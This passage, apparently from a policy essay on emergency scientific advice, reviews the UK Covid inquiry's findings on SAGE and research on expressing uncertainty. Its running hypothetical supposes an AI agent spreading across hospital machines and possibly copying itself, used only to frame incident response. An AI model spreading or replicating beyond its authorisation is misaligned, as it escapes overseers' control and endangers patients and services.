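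Advisers were also slow to give up on containing the virus. According to BBC News, the inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March, but that the scientists did not advise a change because they didn't know how widely the virus had spread. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment.

The formula works in hours as well as days. If the AI agent in the hospital case doubled the number of machines it controlled every half hour, it would control four times as many at the five o'clock decision as it did an hour earlier. Nobody there knows the doubling time, or whether the agent is spreading steadily. An adviser could still show the official the calculation for a slow and a fast spread, and say which check would show which one is happening.

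### From a discussion to a minute

SAGE's official written output was its minutes. University teams brought their results to a modelling sub-group, which compared them and passed its findings to SAGE. After SAGE had discussed the findings, its secretariat drafted the minutes, got approval from the co-chairs, Vallance and Whitty, and sent them round the government. The minutes gave a consensus view because Deirdre Hine's review of swine flu had recommended that ministers receive one rounded statement of the science. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling sub-group, estimated that agreeing the wording added at most two days. If infections double every three days, they grow by about 60 per cent in two days. Hallett still thought the delay worthwhile, because ministers got a view that several disciplines had tested.

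Whitty told the inquiry that SAGE was supposed to give a central view and, where necessary, the spread of opinion around it. In practice the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally rated how confident SAGE was. Whitty and Vallance tried to describe the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson in person, but this helped only people who were in the room or later read a note of the conversation. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling sub-group, complained that a single view gave ministers "an overly limited set of options". Whitty agreed that SAGE should have marked its findings as high or low confidence from the beginning.

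SAGE's minutes of 13 March show how a consensus can mislead. They record unanimous agreement that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. That was reasonable to expect once restrictions ended, and Britain did have a second wave. But a minister could easily take it as a reason not to suppress the first one. The statement didn't compare deaths under each policy, or address what Britain could do with the time suppression gained. To show ministers that the important question was still open, SAGE could have written, "Suppression would probably delay many infections, and we don't know whether better treatment or a vaccine would arrive in that time."

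SAGE had also done little work on the alternative. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the inquiry that his colleagues were slow to study lockdowns in detail because he wasn't sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. The scientists were guessing what ministers would tolerate while ministers waited for their advice on what was necessary. An adviser who leaves out an option because it seems politically impossible is making a political decision, probably without ministers noticing.

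Until mid-March 2020 the plan was to slow the epidemic with limited restrictions and produce a manageable wave. Vallance later admitted that the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the wave so precisely, according to BBC News. According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, Hallett discussed the advice up to 14 and 15 March under the heading "Flawed scientific advice". On 16 March the government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home.

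### Where the 23,000 deaths come from

The inquiry's best-known finding is that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) attributes approximately 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020 to the delay. In her statement on the inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett also expressed this figure as a 48 per cent reduction in deaths, which implies a first-wave total of about 48,000.

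The figure matches a result that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2021. They fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths, hospital admissions and antibody surveys from the English regions, then ran it again with the lockdown a week earlier. In the second run, deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600, a difference of 23,000. The model's range for the 25,600 was 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown might have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths, but most people who heard "23,000" never heard that range.

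The estimate is lower than the simple formula would suggest. A 48 per cent cut in deaths means the extra week multiplied them by about 1.9, a doubling time of more than seven days. This is probably because people had begun to stay at home after 16 March, which slowed the growth of infections in that final week.

Critics of the figure argue that the slowdown went further than this. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, used dates of death to estimate when the people who died had caught the virus. He found that fatal infections had probably started to fall before the lockdown. If he is right, voluntary caution and the milder restrictions had already reversed the epidemic's growth, and a model that attributes most of that reversal to the lockdown will overestimate the effect of an earlier lockdown.

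But even if Wood is right, timing mattered, because whatever turned the epidemic around would have done so with fewer people infected if it had happened a week sooner. The inquiry found that earlier advisory restrictions might have made the compulsory lockdown shorter, or even unnecessary. The figure also stops at 1 July, so it doesn't account for people who would have survived the spring but died in the second wave. Nor does it account for the harm that lockdowns did. It is good evidence that a week's delay in March 2020 led to many more deaths, but weak evidence for any exact number.

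### September: a list of options

England lifted most of its restrictions on 4 July 2020, although advisers had warned that doing so was high-risk. By September the virus was spreading quickly again. The *SAGE 57 minutes* (2020), from a meeting on 17 September, put R, the average number of people each infected person infects, at 1.1 to 1.4. An epidemic grows when R is above 1, and SAGE thought no single measure was likely to bring it below 1.

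On 21 September SAGE gave ministers a shortlist, in minutes later released by the UK Government. It said that infections might be doubling every seven days and listed five measures for ministers to consider introducing immediately:

- a "circuit-breaker", meaning a short lockdown to bring infections back to a low level
- advice to work from home for everyone who could
- a ban on meeting other households indoors at home
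- the closure of bars, restaurants, gyms and hairdressers
- online teaching at universities and colleges.

This was much better advice than SAGE had given in March. SAGE told ministers what they could do and had "high confidence" that single measures would not be enough. An accompanying paper, also released by the UK Government, warned that more than 90 per cent of people could still catch the virus and that failing to act would have "catastrophic consequences". BBC News' *Covid* reported SAGE's estimate that a circuit-breaker as strict as the rules in late May could set the epidemic back by about 28 days or more, though the country might need several circuit-breakers.

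A scientist pointed out to the Science Media Centre, which collects expert comments for journalists, that the paper made it very hard to tell how strong the evidence was for each measure. A minister choosing between closing gyms and moving lectures online would have wanted to know whether researchers had measured each effect or inferred it.

Ministers were also getting advice from the Treasury, which had no equivalent of SAGE. Hallett describes a briefing paper that advised the chancellor, the finance minister, to "push back strongly" against a circuit-breaker and called its economic effects "catastrophic", but didn't analyse what would happen to the economy without one. Ministers therefore had papers describing a catastrophe whether they ordered the lockdown or refused it, and nobody had compared the two on a common scale. The Treasury's chief economic adviser told the inquiry that there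 were too many unknowns for reliable predictions. Even so, since SAGE was warning of a growing epidemic, the Treasury paper could have compared a short lockdown in September with a longer one in November.

Johnson did look for other opinions. On 20 September he met with Edmunds, the Oxford professor Carl Heneghan, Sweden's state epidemiologist Anders Tegnell and others. Edmunds told him that the response had to be fast and large and waiting would lead to far more cases. In *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* (2023), Johnson recalled that he greatly respected Edmunds but had always put him at the "gloomier end of the spectrum". Johnson wanted to give the "rule of six", a new limit on the size of gatherings, a chance to work.

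It was sensible to seek out dissent and to ask whether existing measures might be enough. But SAGE had already warned that the rule of six was unlikely to be effective, according to *Covid Inquiry* (2025), an account of the inquiry's findings on the local blog East Devon Watch. Johnson also doesn't seem to have decided how long to wait or what would count as failure. He could have agreed in advance to begin the circuit-breaker if R was still above 1 in two weeks. Four days after the meeting, the *SAGE 59 minutes* (2020) put R at 1.2 to 1.5 and noted that further measures would work better the earlier they were introduced.

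Johnson may not have fully understood what waiting meant. In July, Vallance had written in his private notes that the prime minister "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". In June he had noted that Johnson found relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand. A forecast that an earthquake is "a hundred times more likely" is hard to interpret for the same reason. Vallance didn't think Johnson was uniquely bad at this, and many ministers lacked confidence with technical material. An adviser can avoid mentioning doubling times by saying, "If you decide next Monday instead of today, we expect each day's infections to put about twice as many people in hospital."

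The government adopted SAGE's advice piecemeal. It advised people to work from home the day after the SAGE meeting, as VICE's *UK Coronavirus Restrictions Likely to Go Further, Minister Admits* reports. From 24 September it required pubs and restaurants to close by 10 p.m., and in October it divided England into three tiers of restrictions. It rejected the circuit-breaker, and England entered a second national lockdown on 5 November.

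The inquiry found that a circuit-breaker in late September or early October could have shortened that lockdown or possibly prevented it. This is plausible but uncertain. Wales began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October, nearly three weeks after advisers had called for further restrictions. Infections there fell but climbed again within weeks, much as SAGE's warning about repeated lockdowns had implied. Scotland avoided a national lockdown that autumn by quickly imposing strict local measures, so a circuit-breaker may not have been the only workable option.

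### An old curve on television

On 31 October 2020 Johnson announced the second lockdown at a televised press conference, where Vallance and Whitty presented the evidence. One slide showed possible deaths over the winter, and its highest curve passed 4,000 a day. That curve was about three weeks old, and the modellers who produced it had since lowered their estimates. It implied roughly 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when reported deaths were averaging about a quarter of that.

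The curves came from draft reasonable worst-case scenarios, which assumed that the government would take no further action. Hallett found that ministers failed to distinguish such "what if" scenarios from forecasts. Whitty told her that nobody had presented the scenarios as predictions but that people often took them that way, as they had with the figure of 65,000 deaths from swine flu.

A similar misunderstanding had begun on 21 September, when Vallance showed the public what would happen if cases doubled every week. About 3,100 cases a day in mid-September would become about 50,000 by mid-October, after four doublings. He stressed that it was not a prediction. By 13 October Britain was reporting about 17,000 cases a day. This was a serious increase, but some people took it as proof that he had exaggerated.

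When deaths did not follow the October curve, politicians and newspapers attacked the modellers. The UK Statistics Authority, the watchdog for government figures, called on the government to publish the data and assumptions behind such slides. Deaths never reached the highest figure on the chart, but they still peaked above 1,200 a day in January 2021, after a more transmissible variant had spread.

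The government could have justified a lockdown without the curve, because hospital admissions were rising and a forecast for the next few weeks would have shown when beds might run out. Before an adviser shows the public a projection, somebody should label it with the date of the data, its assumptions and the latest real figure. Putting the real figure beside the projected one on this slide would have revealed the problem before the broadcast.

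### Should advisers say what they would do?

SAGE worked on the principle that advisers agree on the evidence and officials decide, or, as Vallance put it, "science advisers advise and ministers decide". The main argument for leaving decisions to ministers is democratic. A lockdown closes schools, ruins businesses and separates families, and voters can remove the ministers who order one but not the epidemiologists who favour it. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer during the pandemic, added a practical argument for advisers agreeing first. If they gave the prime minister conflicting opinions, he would ask which one to listen to, and would end up relying on one person's judgement instead of a view that many experts had tested.

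This worked badly in March, because the tested view was wrong about what stage the epidemic had reached, and the minutes gave ministers little reason to doubt it. In September the evidence reached Johnson and he made the decision, so responsibility for it was clear. The principle worked as it should in that case, but it cannot prevent a bad decision.

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, describes another role in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). An "honest broker" sets out the range of policies and explains what each would do, so that officials can choose according to their own values. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions from officials, while an "issue advocate" tries to narrow their choice to a preferred policy. Pielke also warns about advisers who present a preference as if the science required it. He thinks honest brokering usually needs a group, because one expert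 is unlikely to treat every option fairly.

An honest broker would have helped most in March 2020. Someone whose job was to list every serious option would have had to include a lockdown, whether or not the modellers thought it politically feasible. New Zealand set out its options in public. On 21 March its prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced four alert levels, each with its own restrictions, and put the country on level two, so people knew what the next step was before the government took it. By 25 March the country had moved to level four, a full lockdown, with only a few hundred known cases and no deaths. New Zealand is remote and had more warning than Britain, so its success doesn't prove that a list of levels would have protected London.

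In September SAGE came close to Pielke's model, but ministers still chose to wait. SAGE's list of five measures covered only their effects on health and behaviour, because economic advice came from the Treasury. A complete set of options would have shown the health and economic harms together. Pielke's approach also takes time and depends on officials who are willing to choose, and a list of five measures may have made it easier for Johnson to pick the mildest ones.

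Other scientists think advisers should say which option they favour, and speak publicly if ministers ignore them. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, formed Independent SAGE in the spring of 2020, mainly because the official SAGE kept its membership, minutes and reports secret. The group advised the public directly and argued for particular policies, including an attempt to eliminate the virus from Britain. Its best argument is that secrecy protects ministers at the public's expense. The minutes of SAGE's 21 September meeting came out three weeks later, on 12 October. If infections had really been doubling every seven days, they would have grown eightfold before the public could learn that ministers had rejected a lockdown.

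The minutes had an effect once they were public. Within a day, the leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer, called for a circuit-breaker, but the government did not order a lockdown until the end of October. More openness might therefore have helped in September, but a stronger role for advisers in March would probably have made things worse, because they would largely have recommended the plan that failed. On 14 March, more than 200 scientists outside SAGE signed an open letter asking for tougher measures. They were right about the urgency, but ministers had no simple way to know that these scientists understood the epidemic better than the government's own advisers.

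Sweden gave its experts more influence than Britain did. Ministers largely left the response to an independent public health agency, with Tegnell as its public face, and the agency relied mostly on voluntary measures. Sweden's official commission later agreed with much of that approach but criticised the government for depending too heavily on one agency and for not taking stronger action early. Sweden's death toll over the whole pandemic compares well with much of Europe's, so the commission's complaint was about who made the decisions as well as the results.

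Public campaigning also causes problems inside government. If ministers expect their advisers to criticise them on television, they may choose quieter advisers or tell them less. Independent SAGE's name was also so close to SAGE's that the public could have been unsure whose advice they were hearing.

Whitty took a useful middle course on 12 October, a few hours after Johnson announced the tiers. He said publicly that he was "not confident" the new measures would be enough to stop the virus spreading, The Independent reported. His doubt that the policy would achieve its aim was a technical judgement, and he left the choice of policy to ministers. Advisers should be free to voice such doubts in public whenever officials have stated an aim. If an official asks advisers what they would do, they should answer honestly and distinguish the evidence from their own view of what matters.

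### "Following the science"

Ministers made the adviser's role less clear by saying they were "following the science". They used some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett criticised it because it implied that science alone had settled decisions that also depended on the economy, politics and practicality. She also said it suggested that scientists had a single fixed view, when they disagreed and were learning quickly.

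Johnson told the inquiry that after talking to Whitty on 28 February he could see the limits of the phrase "following the science", because many of the decisions involved moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could resolve. But his government kept using it. Vallance said that people had wanted to "slightly hide behind this at times". Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, thought that decision-makers had used it as a shield when their choices were unpopular. Scientists appeared beside ministers at press conferences, with nobody there to explain the economic or operational evidence. Hallett thought the phrase might have contributed to the abuse that some scientists received.

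Claiming to follow the science made later decisions harder to explain. A government that says this in March has to explain in October why it rejected SAGE's advice. An understandable defence is that people were frightened and wanted to know that the government was acting rationally. Arlene Foster, Northern Ireland's first minister, called the phrase "something of a comfort blanket". Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, managed better on 23 April, when she told the public that the science would never be exact and that she would also have to make careful judgements. Hallett suggested "informed by the science", though she admitted that it still leaves out the other considerations. A minister could name them: "Our scientists advise a short lockdown. I have decided against it for now because of the cost to jobs, and I will look at it again on 5 October."

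### What officials asked, and whom

SAGE's advice also suffered because officials often asked poor questions. Vallance said officials wanted more detail than the evidence could support, and requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed the modellers. Other groups received questions so vague that they had to rewrite them before starting work. Some departments sent requests directly to sub-groups, with deadlines that one chair called almost impossible.

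Many scientists did not know what the government was trying to achieve. Robert Hoyle, a science official in Wales, asked about the strategy at his first meeting and learned only that it was to reduce harm. Without an aim, an adviser can't tell which options are relevant. In the hospital case, "Can we keep urgent surgery running at all nine hospital groups tonight, and what would we have to give up to be sure?" is a better question than "How bad is it?" because it gives the adviser something specific to work out.

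The scientists rarely learned what happened to their answers either. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural science sub-group, said that its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Vallance and Whitty kept government discussions out of SAGE to protect its independence. Hallett thought officials could have told the scientists more about how they used the advice without risking that independence. Commissioning improved from the summer of 2020, when officials began to sort and track requests. From December, the head of the government's Covid taskforce also attended SAGE to explain which policies were realistic.

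Choosing the experts was a related problem. In January 2020 Vallance and Whitty, with SAGE's secretariat, picked the first people to invite, mostly specialists in the most relevant fields, including some who had worked on earlier emergencies such as Ebola. This was quick, but Vallance acknowledged that it favoured people who were already known. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, said that researchers from two London institutions dominated the modelling sub-group and that this made its advice less robust. The modellers initially had no links with the behavioural scientists, although the models depended on how people would behave.

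Whitty cautioned that inviting every possible group would have made SAGE "impossibly large" and left less time for argument. He was right about the meetings, but the government could have found a wider range of people before the emergency. In an AI incident, the chief adviser would probably also be tempted to call the model specialists they already know and overlook people who run the affected services, such as a hospital's booking desk.

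### What the government changed

Hallett made 19 recommendations, several of them about scientific advice. She asked the government to keep a register of experts, refresh it through open calls, and invite representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to SAGE from the start. She also asked it to give participants proper terms, including pay when the work takes them away from their jobs, and help with their security. During a major emergency, she wanted governments to publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible, with exceptions for matters such as national security and personal safety.

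Some of her most useful proposals are in the body of the report rather than its formal recommendations. She wanted SAGE's minutes to state how confident the group is, explain the causes of any uncertainty and offer "a menu of options". She thought it unrealistic to record every variation of opinion in a fast-moving crisis. But a minute could note an important minority view in two sentences, such as, "Two of the twelve modellers think infections are doubling every three days. If they are right, hospitals will fill by 4 April." Writing this would take less time than reaching the consensus did, and ministers would see why the disagreement matters.

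The UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with the recommendations in its response of 25 March. It had already changed its guidance so that the chief scientific advisers of the three devolved governments can observe SAGE from the start. It said a register of experts already existed, promised to improve during 2026 how it selects them, and said it would explore open calls as a longer-term ambition. It plans to update the terms for participants by 2027. It was more cautious about publication, and promised to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicably possible but made no comparable commitment for economic advice.

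The UK government issued its current SAGE guidance in December 2024, before Hallett reported. It calls for the "most appropriate, rather than the most accessible" experts. It leaves economic advice to the Treasury, so ministers could again receive two separate accounts of the same decision. It tells the secretariat to advise SAGE participants against taking public positions on policy, though people from outside government may speak freely on other matters. The guidance doesn't settle whether "this measure will probably not work" counts as a position on policy, so an adviser would be wise to ask before the emergency begins.

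It also doesn't set a deadline for publishing minutes. SAGE will publish "as and when appropriate", and may withhold material that concerns national security or policies still under development. In its 2026 response, the government added that sharing advice might do harm when an emergency has novel features, and left the decision to the government of the day. That exception could be necessary in an AI incident caused by an attacker, but ministers could also use it to hide that they rejected advice. Someone outside the minister's office could review each decision to withhold advice after a fixed number of days, and the government could publish its reason for withholding the advice even while the advice stays secret.

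## Experiments on how people read stated uncertainty

Hallett wanted SAGE's minutes to record how sure the scientists were. That helps only if ministers understand the words as the scientists meant them, and people often interpret such words differently.

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate calling an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the planner, whose staff had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had worked on the estimate together and approved its wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Kent wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that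 this disagreement shook him perhaps more than the planner's reaction had.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that matched phrases to odds. Their first version had eleven phrases, which was finer than the evidence could support, so they cut it to five, from "almost certain" (93 per cent, give or take about 6) to "almost certainly not" (7 per cent, give or take about 5). They also decided that nobody should put a modifier in front of "possible". They reserved the word for important things whose odds nobody could estimate, so that readers would know to make a contingency plan. Some colleagues laughed at the table, one complained of "bogus precision", and Kent gave up on printing it in every estimate. A survey reported by David Wark in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" but still found much disagreement about other phrases.

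### Three yardsticks

Governments eventually adopted tables like Kent's. A probability yardstick ties phrases such as "likely" to fixed ranges of probability, so that readers can check what the writer meant. The UK government says its Defence Intelligence developed one in the early 2000s, and its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the current version. American intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a scale from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

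| British intelligence | American intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance: up to 5% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
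| Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95% or more | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

Suppose advisers in London and Washington both put the chance that an AI agent has copied itself at 40 per cent. The British adviser will call this a "realistic possibility" and the American will call it "unlikely". An IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". Ministers comparing the British and American papers could easily spend ten minutes trying to resolve a difference that is only in the wording.

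The IPCC's ranges overlap, so something with a 95 per cent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The British yardstick leaves small gaps between its ranges and has no phrase for exactly 50 per cent. That omission may be useful, because people often fall back on fifty-fifty when a question is complicated. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) cites research showing that intelligence estimates of 50 per cent tend to be especially inaccurate. Mastrandrea and colleagues told IPCC authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know.

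### Putting the number beside the word

A table defining probability terms does little good if readers don't consult it. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which members of the public in 24 countries read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. The study collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. One group could look up the IPCC's table, while the other saw the numerical range in every sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

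In every sample, people took the phrases to mean something closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, so they thought a "very unlikely" danger was more probable, and a "very likely" one less probable, than the scientists did. Putting the numerical range in the sentence raised the share of answers that matched the IPCC's meaning from 27 to 40 per cent. People who had to click a link to see the table did so about one time in eight.

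Forty per cent is still low for people who had the answer in front of them. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma of SciDev.Net that some respondents may have let their own views about the climate influence their answers. The IPCC's ranges also contributed. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, described how he and his colleagues derived new ranges from the way Americans ordinarily use the words. When they reanalysed the British and Australian answers, about 40 per cent fitted the new ranges, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's. He recommended changing the table, but *Confident, likely, or both* notes that the IPCC's scheme has stayed the same since 2010 despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently.

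The American yardstick, whose ranges don't overlap one another, did better in a similar test. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, eight sentences from American intelligence reports. They measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If the yardstick means 5 to 20 per cent and a reader answers 1 to 15, the two ranges share 10 percentage points of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53 per cent. The overlap averaged 32 per cent for readers who saw only the words and 66 per cent for those who also saw the numbers in brackets. Offering a link to the table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, made little difference.

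To some extent, the people who saw the brackets were just copying them out, but an adviser would want a minister to do the same. None of these volunteers was an official or had an emergency to deal with. Still, a health secretary with an hour to decide is hardly more likely than a volunteer at home to look up a table.

### The odds on bin Laden

Numbers alone did not help Barack Obama much when he asked his advisers, at a meeting in March 2011, how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put it as high as 95 per cent. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director of intelligence, said 60 per cent. Most of those present said about 80 per cent, and some said as low as 40 or even 30. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion".

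Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the advisers should have combined the figures themselves. If one urn has 40 red marbles in every 100 and another has 80, and you must draw from one without knowing which is which, your chance of a red marble is 60 per cent, the average of the two. By the same reasoning, four equally believable estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent give an average of 69 per cent. The estimates may not be equally believable. The lowest came from a "red team" with orders to argue against the evidence, and the highest came from the CIA team leader, who might have grown attached to the theory. But removing both hardly changes the result, because the remaining two average 70 per cent.

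According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, Obama put the odds at about fifty-fifty, which gave too much weight to his most sceptical advisers. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, disputes this and interprets Obama's later remarks as a rejection of the whole exercise. Obama did say the figures "disguised uncertainty". Either way, he had to work out for himself why his advisers differed.

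Morell thought the reason was experience. Working on the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had made him wary of partial evidence. He and the others had all seen the same intelligence about Abbottabad, so averaging their estimates makes sense. Averaging would be a mistake if they had seen different evidence. Suppose a security team finds an odd login at one hospital and puts the chance of an intrusion at 30 per cent. The developer's engineers, who haven't heard about the login, find the hospital's address in the agent's logs and say 40 per cent. Once each side knows what the other found, both should probably go well above 40 per cent. This will happen often in an AI incident, so advisers should share their evidence before giving their odds.

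An average also leaves out how good the evidence is, which a confidence rating should convey. Before tossing an ordinary coin, you can put the chance of heads at 50 per cent with high confidence, because nothing you could learn beforehand would change it. You might also say 50 per cent about a hospital that nobody has checked, but a technician could move that figure to nearly 0 or nearly 100 in twenty minutes. The two figures are equally useful to an official who has to choose immediately, but the difference matters a great deal to one who can wait twenty minutes. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want confidence to describe how far new information might move an estimate.

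British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complicated and changeable the subject is. They also state what is causing the uncertainty and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. American analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. The IPCC's five levels of confidence reflect the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree.

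*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes three reasons for low confidence: the evidence is unreliable, reasonable opinions vary widely, or new information could easily change the estimate. In the paper's experiment, each reason influenced national security professionals' views of a high-stakes decision differently. An official who hears only "low confidence" has to guess which reason the adviser means.

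### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many advisers worry that they will look incompetent if they admit how little they know. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text giving one figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the estimate of 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated their trust on a seven-point scale:

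| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The estimate and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The estimate and a vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop for the range could easily be chance, but the drop for the vague warning was unlikely to be. Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number very slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague warning lowered it by 0.55. A range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. This also held for immigration figures, regardless of readers' views on immigration.

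The same researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who read that the rate was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the other readers did.

In these experiments, adding only the word "estimated" or "around" did not make people think a number was any less certain, so a minister will probably miss such a word too. In one experiment, a range lowered trust in the number only when it came without a central figure. Doubling or halving the width of the range made little difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers may notice that there is a range without taking in how wide it is, so the adviser should say, "That is a very wide range, and it could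 change what you decide."

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the unemployment test with Covid-19 figures. They ran it with 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020, when many of them were frightened. Participants read that about 17 per cent of people in their seventies who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care, and some also saw the range of 10 to 34 per cent. The range slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in its source, while a vague warning of uncertainty lowered both. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, ranges had a similarly small effect when the figures were forecasts of deaths. The evidence is not entirely consistent, though. Kerr and colleagues also cite a Covid study in which a range for future deaths reduced people's trust in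 scientists.

*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 article, describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues on what happens when a first estimate turns out to be wrong, which a single reading can't show. People first heard a government representative talk about Covid vaccines and later learned that the vaccines worked less well than they'd been told. Trust generally fell, but it fell less among people whose first message had admitted uncertainty.

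The participants in these experiments were all rating strangers, whereas a minister may have known the chief scientific adviser for years and has other ways to judge them. The finding that vague warnings do harm probably carries over best to briefings. An official can't use "it could be higher or lower", and can't tell from it whether the adviser has thought about how much.

### Officials as subjects

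In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions, with the chances described in words or in numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This contradicts the common fear that numbers make officials reckless because a figure like "70 per cent" sounds scientific.

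If a numerical estimate makes officials more willing to wait for more information, that is encouraging for a decision about a military strike, where waiting is usually the cautious choice. The benefit is less clear in a live AI incident, because if the agent is spreading, another hour of checks may be the official's riskiest option. An adviser who gives a number should also say what harm a delay could do.

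The same experiments found a risk for advisers: using numbers made the professionals more overconfident when they estimated probabilities themselves, particularly those who were worst at the task. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, later tested 1,894 national security officials and found that they were generally too sure of their judgements, but that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. A department could give that training to everyone on its emergency rota this month, though nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain after a night without sleep.

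Officials also differ in technical knowledge. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a study of how decision-makers handle intelligence produced with the help of AI, found that their understanding of AI varied greatly. They were more willing to trust such intelligence when a source they could interpret without AI confirmed it. So an adviser who says that the model's own report and the hospital's door records agree will probably persuade more ministers than one who explains how reliable the model is.

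These studies come closest to the hospital case, but their subjects were answering questions in a survey or a classroom. They had no one phoning them for an answer and no patient who would miss an operation if they were wrong.

### False precision

Kent still has critics. The UK government has its analysts use words instead of figures such as 55 per cent, because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data and a number would look too precise. This objection is especially strong for AI incidents, because an adviser who says there is a 30 per cent chance that an agent has spread may have only a handful of earlier cases for comparison, and another competent adviser might say 15 or 50.

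One reply is that the adviser already has a number, even if they haven't said it. A questioner can find it by offering a choice of two bets with the same prize. The adviser wins the first if the agent turns out to be in a second hospital, and the second if they draw a red marble from an urn of 100, 30 of them red. If they prefer the first bet, they think the chance is above 30 per cent. The questioner then changes the number of red marbles until the adviser can't choose, and the percentage of red marbles is the adviser's estimate. This method measures what the adviser believes but not how good that belief is, so a confidence rating should go with the estimate.

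There is also evidence that precise probabilities carry more information than broad bands. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) took 888,328 forecasts of world events and rounded them into bands like those of the yardsticks, so that 60 and 75 per cent both became "likely". The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. But these forecasters were taking part in a tournament, answering clear questions whose answers would become known. An adviser on a new kind of AI incident has had no such practice and cannot tell 30 per cent from 33, so figures to the nearest ten per cent would be sensible.

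The objection is also weaker than it seems, because a British analyst who writes "unlikely" has already chosen 25 to 35 per cent, and readers who don't know the table just can't see that choice. American defence intelligence saw some merit in using percentages as early as January 1976, when, according to the CIA, it began an experiment with them in two of its main series of reports.

### Fatalism, false alarms and panic

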